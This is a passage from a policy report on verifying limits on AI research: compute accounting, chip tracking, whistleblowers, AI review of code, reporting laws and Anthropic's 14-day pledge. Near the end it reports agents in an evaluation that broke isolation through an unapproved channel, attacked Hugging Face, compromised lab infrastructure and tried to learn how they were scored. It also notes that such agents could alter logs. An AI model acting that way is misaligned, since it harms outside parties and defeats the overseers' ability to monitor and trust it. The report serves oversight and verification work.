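Some of the other improvements needed many chips for very little time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s but a negligible number of operations. Nine of the 36 improvements used a negligible number of operations, so counting chip-hours could miss even some research that needs a large cluster.

Barnett's estimate could be wrong in either direction. It counts only published experiments, and the failed attempts may have used much more computing. Some ideas also needed larger trials later to confirm that they worked at scale. But researchers under a strict limit would probably waste less computing. The list omits the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all improvements to later stages of training.

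The amount of hardware needed for new improvements was also growing about 2.1-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, a typical improvement would need around 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the example cluster, and accounting would have a reasonable chance of detecting it.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason not to treat all 36 improvements alike. It estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more as the amount of compute grows. A discovery made on a few chips may therefore be of little use until someone applies it in a large run, which is much easier to detect. This is somewhat reassuring, but the transformer took little compute to invent and was very valuable at scale. A lab that made a similar discovery in secret could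 keep it until an agreement collapsed.

Better algorithms also make the verifier's job harder. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and conclude that verifiers will have to monitor more and more computing to detect the same capability. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years, even if chips didn't improve.

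Small jobs on known chips may be detectable. Baker and colleagues discuss security features inside the chips that would sign a record of every job, and devices that copy the data passing between chips. In principle, signed records could cover eight-chip projects as well as large ones. But researchers have repeatedly broken such security features, and replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Devices between servers would probably capture little of the data from an eight-chip job, because the job can fit inside a single server.

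### Chips in undeclared places

None of these checks covers chips the verifier doesn't know about. To find those, Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory until their destruction and inspecting a random sample to see whether they are where their owners said. This is much better at detecting large diversions than small ones. If inspectors check one chip in every hundred, they are almost certain to pick at least one of 1,000 missing chips, but have only an 8 per cent chance of picking at least one of eight. Chips sold before tracking began would be even harder to account for, and Baker and colleagues suggest that owners of small quantities could be exempt.

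Satellite images, electricity records and purchases of cooling equipment can help to find a big data centre, unless it is underground or disguised as another kind of building. These methods are less useful for finding a group of eight chips, which needs no special building.

The remaining way to detect a secret project is through people who know about it. A large AI project has many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 people for Gemini. Baker and colleagues would let staff speak privately to the verifier at an office outside the company's control, and would routinely send many employees there so that a visit didn't draw attention to anyone. They would also rely on national intelligence agencies. But a secret project on eight chips might involve three or four carefully chosen people, and fewer as AI agents take over more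 of the research. Baker and colleagues suggest training the agents to report violations, though the people running a secret project could presumably undo that training.

Research declarations would not directly help to find such a project, but they might help later if a method developed in secret appeared in a declared project with no record of where it came from.

### Whether AI can review the research

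After the verifier has found a small job and confirmed that it ran as logged, someone still has to read the code and decide whether the job belongs to the declared project. A large lab may run thousands of jobs a month, so AI would probably do most of the reading. Baker and colleagues have proposed using AI models to inspect code and data for signs of deception.

Some evidence about AI's judgement of research is discouraging. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Tossing a coin would do as well as that model about one time in 25. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two of them scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

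*TASTE* measures whether a model can recognise a good proposal, which is a different skill from telling whether a job fits a plan, since a poor project can follow its declaration perfectly. Matching jobs to plans is more like comparing a trial's registration with its later versions or its published paper, which language models already do fairly well. The low scores are more worrying for the review before a project starts, because forecasting where a project will lead, as the draft treaty requires, takes some idea of which proposals are likely to work.

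## What AI companies already declare and what their records have shown

AI labs tell governments and the public a good deal about models they have already built but much less about research they plan to do. The only US requirement to report planned work lasted less than fifteen months.

### Reporting planned training runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training them. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Developers also had to report how they protected the finished model and how it performed in safety tests.

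In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company would notify the bureau if it was carrying out a covered training run or planned to start one within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The proposed survey did not include routinely comparing the answers with the company's logs.

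President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. Even if both had been in force, they would not have covered most research. The ten-day fine-tuning run on eight H100s would have had to be about 14,000 times larger to reach the threshold.

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that a fuller report could state how capable the developer expects the model to be, whether that approaches any risk threshold, how the developer will monitor the model during training, and where the computing cluster is. A verifier could later compare the expected capability with the test results. A model far stronger than declared would be a discrepancy, though even honest forecasts of capability are often wrong.

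The European Union's AI Act is in force and covers some future work. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations of training, or after the developer learns that it will. Labs reserve computing capacity well in advance, so they will often know before the run ends. The developer must also keep technical documentation on the model and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. This documentation covers the data, the computing used and the main design choices, including the reasons for them. But it describes how the lab built the model, and the lab can write most of it afterwards.

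Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company for misleading answers, so it could compare what a lab wrote about a model with the model itself. But it has no research plans to check against logs, because the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing on any model before it goes on the market. An agreement that restricted research would have to cover much of what the Act exempts.

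### State laws and three bills in Congress

American states have mostly asked companies to publish their safety policies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared bills in California, New York and Michigan and found that all three would require large developers to publish protocols for assessing risks and securing their models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach in America and abroad.

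California and New York have since passed their bills. California's law also forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they are following their own published frameworks. A false declaration can therefore already be an offence, but these declarations cover a company's general safety practices, not particular research projects.

Congress has moved more slowly. In July 2026, six members of the House introduced a national framework for the most advanced models, as Representative Jay Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank,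 pointed out that it would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures.

By December there were three serious proposals, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards. It no longer overrides stronger state laws.
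- The MONITOR Act also uses independent evaluators, and a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The lab would be describing a model it had already trained.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before a company released them or used them internally.

None of the three appears to require a plan for each research project. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing a model. These bounds would be a declaration about future research, which the on-site evaluators could compare with the company's records. Chip time would be fairly easy to compare, but growth in capabilities would be harder, since a lab may not know how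 much a project will improve a model until the project is finished.

CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Neither power depends on why a lab is doing the work. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. Outside auditors may arrive sooner, because the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire them.

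### Anthropic's fourteen days

In November 2026 Anthropic promised a temporary limit on using its new models for research with a particular purpose. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and announced that the company would try a small version itself. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

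The new model can still do other work during those two weeks, including safety research. Suppose a safety researcher asks it why training jobs keep crashing, and it finds a fault in software that every team uses. Fixing the fault helps both the safety team's experiment and the training of Anthropic's next model. Whether the request broke the pledge depends on what the researcher, or perhaps the researcher's manager, wanted.

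A declaration could make most of the pledge testable. The scheme below uses the fields and records described earlier. Anthropic has not published one like it.

| Question | Declaration | Log entries that would test it | Where the test runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the wait begin? | The end of training, with a fingerprint of the finished model | The last job that changed the model and the first that loaded it | Earlier use of an unfinished version |
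| Which models count? | Every large model in training, with its expected scores | Results of capability tests | One big advance divided into several small ones |
| Who may use the model? | A list of permitted projects and accounts | Each request, with its account and project number | A permitted team passes on an answer |
| What may they use it for? | Each project's aim, steps and measure of success | Prompts, code changes and the jobs that followed | Work that serves both aims |
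| Where may the results go? | No transfer to work on future models during the wait | Histories of code and data files | Ideas that people remember |

Even the first row could cause trouble. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* reproduces a chart of Anthropic's internal models by METR, an independent evaluator. The chart dates each model by the day most employees could use it, which may be some time after training ended. If that gap were ten days, a 14-day wait starting at the end of training would delay most employees' access by only four more days. A check would then need to focus on the few people who had the model from the start.

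The second row matters because labs improve their models in many small steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 14-day wait, maintained as AI takes over more of the research, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. For the longer waits that Amodei recommends, Lifland assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement, and calls that assumption generous. A company that decided for itself which models "advance the frontier" could exempt some of them without breaking its commitment.

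The third row is the easiest to test. If the log showed no requests to the new model for 14 days from the accounts of teams working on the next one, that would answer most of the question. The company would need to explain any request from those accounts during that time.

The check fails in the fourth row for the same reason as in the case of the two labs. Suppose the safety team uses the new model to write 200,000 honest programming solutions, and declares that it will use them to stop an older model from faking test results. The log may match that declaration exactly. On the fifteenth day, another team can train the next model on the same solutions without breaking the pledge. An outsider couldn't tell whether anyone had planned this from the start. A promise never to train a successor on the solutions would help, but the records would then have to cover how those files are used for months.

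Anthropic could avoid most of this by listing the permitted uses, such as safety tests and security work, and forbidding all others until the wait was over. This would work like the Iran deal's ban on certain equipment, where inspectors only had to check whether the parties had approved it. Brinton proposes a simpler rule, under which labs would use only publicly released models for their internal research. A verifier could check this by comparing the model named in each job with a list of released models. But the rule would also keep safety researchers from using the newest model, which is often the one they most need to study.

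People disagree about whether the pledge is worth testing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14-day waits for six generations of models would add up to 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. Lifland thinks the experiment is useful practice. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, several times longer than the wait Anthropic has adopted. Häggström says Amodei will not accept the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same.

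If so, a test of the short pledge would be useful beyond Anthropic. A competitor asked to wait 90 days would want some evidence that the others were waiting too, and a test that worked for 14 days could provide part of it. The test would have to be quick, because a verifier who took a month to compare the records could report a breach only after the wait was over.

Anthropic already has outsiders who might do the checking. It agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei also wants a law giving such evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they can verify that a company's safety practices "operate as described". They would then be comparing what a company declares with what it does, though for safeguards rather than research plans. An evaluator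 with that access could probably read most of the log entries in the table.

### What labs can already count

Any such evaluator would have a lot to read. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At that rate, a hypothetical organisation of 1,000 people would use 31,000 agent-days in ten working days. A small random sample of those would almost certainly miss a single day of prohibited work.

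In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the figure at $2,400. Some of the increase may reflect more expensive models, but the logs have presumably grown too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users used as much as $23,000 a day.

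Much of this work fails, which would also complicate a comparison with a plan. According to the November estimates in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35 per cent. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Even an honest project's log would therefore contain many abandoned attempts and cases where a person stepped in and changed the approach.

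But the labs have shown that software can sort records on this scale. OpenAI classified its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a tiny share.

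This would help a verifier match jobs to the steps in a declaration, but not judge a lab's aims. The two labs with identical fine-tuning runs would both have their work listed under building and running. OpenAI also says its figures cover most of its agents' use, but not all, because its tools change so fast. If the company can't yet count everything its own agents do, a verifier shouldn't treat every gap in a log as suspicious.

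In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. It also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. To produce the 88 per cent figure, Google must have recorded or estimated human involvement in each change. The same records could help show whether Google was following a rule on human oversight like the one in the SAFE AI Act, as long as someone outside the company could check what it had counted as steering.

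The most informative records for a research agreement date from when OpenAI restricted one of its own models. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company confined work on Astra to more secure systems. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

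An outsider reading the same records could confirm that OpenAI had cut back its work on Astra. But OpenAI's researchers found other uses for nearly all the chips, and Anthropic's researchers would probably do the same during a 14-day wait, using an older model. An outsider using compute accounting would then find hardly any idle or unexplained chip time, and couldn't tell from that whether research on future models had slowed.

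OpenAI also said that most of the chip time for Astra experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to runs intended to test improvements in safety and security. A research declaration would contain this kind of label. But OpenAI applied it after the runs, and although it may well be accurate, readers have only the company's word for it. If OpenAI had filed the label with a verifier before each run, along with the safety test it planned to use, the verifier could at least have checked whether the test took place.

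### 1,200 agents that should have been isolated

Records have already contradicted a description of AI work in one serious case. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models, running as agents, had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

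METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had not filed a declaration with a verifier, so this case did not test the scheme. But the evaluation's stated design was that each agent worked alone, and the records showed that they had not. METR could establish this without knowing what any agent wanted. Under a research agreement, "these agents will not communicate" would be an excellent entry in a declaration because a single message would disprove it.

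The target of the attack was the first to report it publicly. As in the mail gateway example, this is a good reason to give a verifier some records that the lab doesn't control. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Such agents might be able to alter a log kept on the same machines, even if nobody at the lab intended to deceive a verifier.

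Motive was harder to establish. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. Either aim could lead an agent to break into the same system, so a list of its actions might not show which aim it had. METR also looked at the agents' reasoning, which language models often write out as they work. Human researchers rarely leave this kind of evidence about their purpose, so AI research done by agents may be easier to verify in this respect.

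That evidence has limits. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behaviour. The main motive describes the group as a whole, and some of the 700 agents may have joined for other reasons or followed the rest. The agents' reasoning also could not reveal the purpose of the people who gave them the task. A lab hiding restricted research could give its agents the same cover story it gave the verifier. Even reasoning that accurately reflected what the agents were told would then misstate the lab's purpose.

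### Secrecy and paperwork

OpenAI says it will keep publishing figures on its research while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". The concern is reasonable, and it is stronger for declarations than for reports like OpenAI's, because a competitor who saw a file of next month's projects would learn what the lab thought was worth trying. It would learn very little from a total of last month's experiments.

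Anthropic's embedded evaluators partly answer this objection. If a company can give outsiders roughly the access its employees have, it can presumably let them read a research plan on its premises. The plan would never have to leave the building, like the laser scans at Rokkasho. But Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily, and it might be less willing to share its plans with a rival government, as the draft treaty would require.

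A verifier's collection of research plans would be one more target for spies, but plans and logs are evidently not perfectly safe on the labs' own systems either. While it delayed training its next model, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues internally.

The paperwork looks more manageable. A lab with forty projects would file about a thousand staged declarations a year. At two hours each, they would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee, and agents could do some of the drafting from records the lab already keeps. Waiting for approval would probably burden a lab more than writing the forms.

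The burden would be relatively heavier for small companies. The draft Great American AI Act, which the FRONTIER Act grew out of, covered only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Exempting smaller developers is sensible in a law about very large models, but it would be riskier in an agreement on research, because a company with far less revenue can afford eight H100s.

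Another criticism of voluntary disclosure is that companies decide what to reveal. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups told the Senate's leaders that the labs' transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for independent audits that companies could not refuse.

Amodei (2026) had conceded much the same a few days earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for embedded evaluators partly because Anthropic's own reports, though hundreds of pages long, leave the company "choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report can be incomplete. OpenAI wants the law to require it and other companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement in public. That would cover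 what their research had already achieved, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have offered to file its plans in advance.
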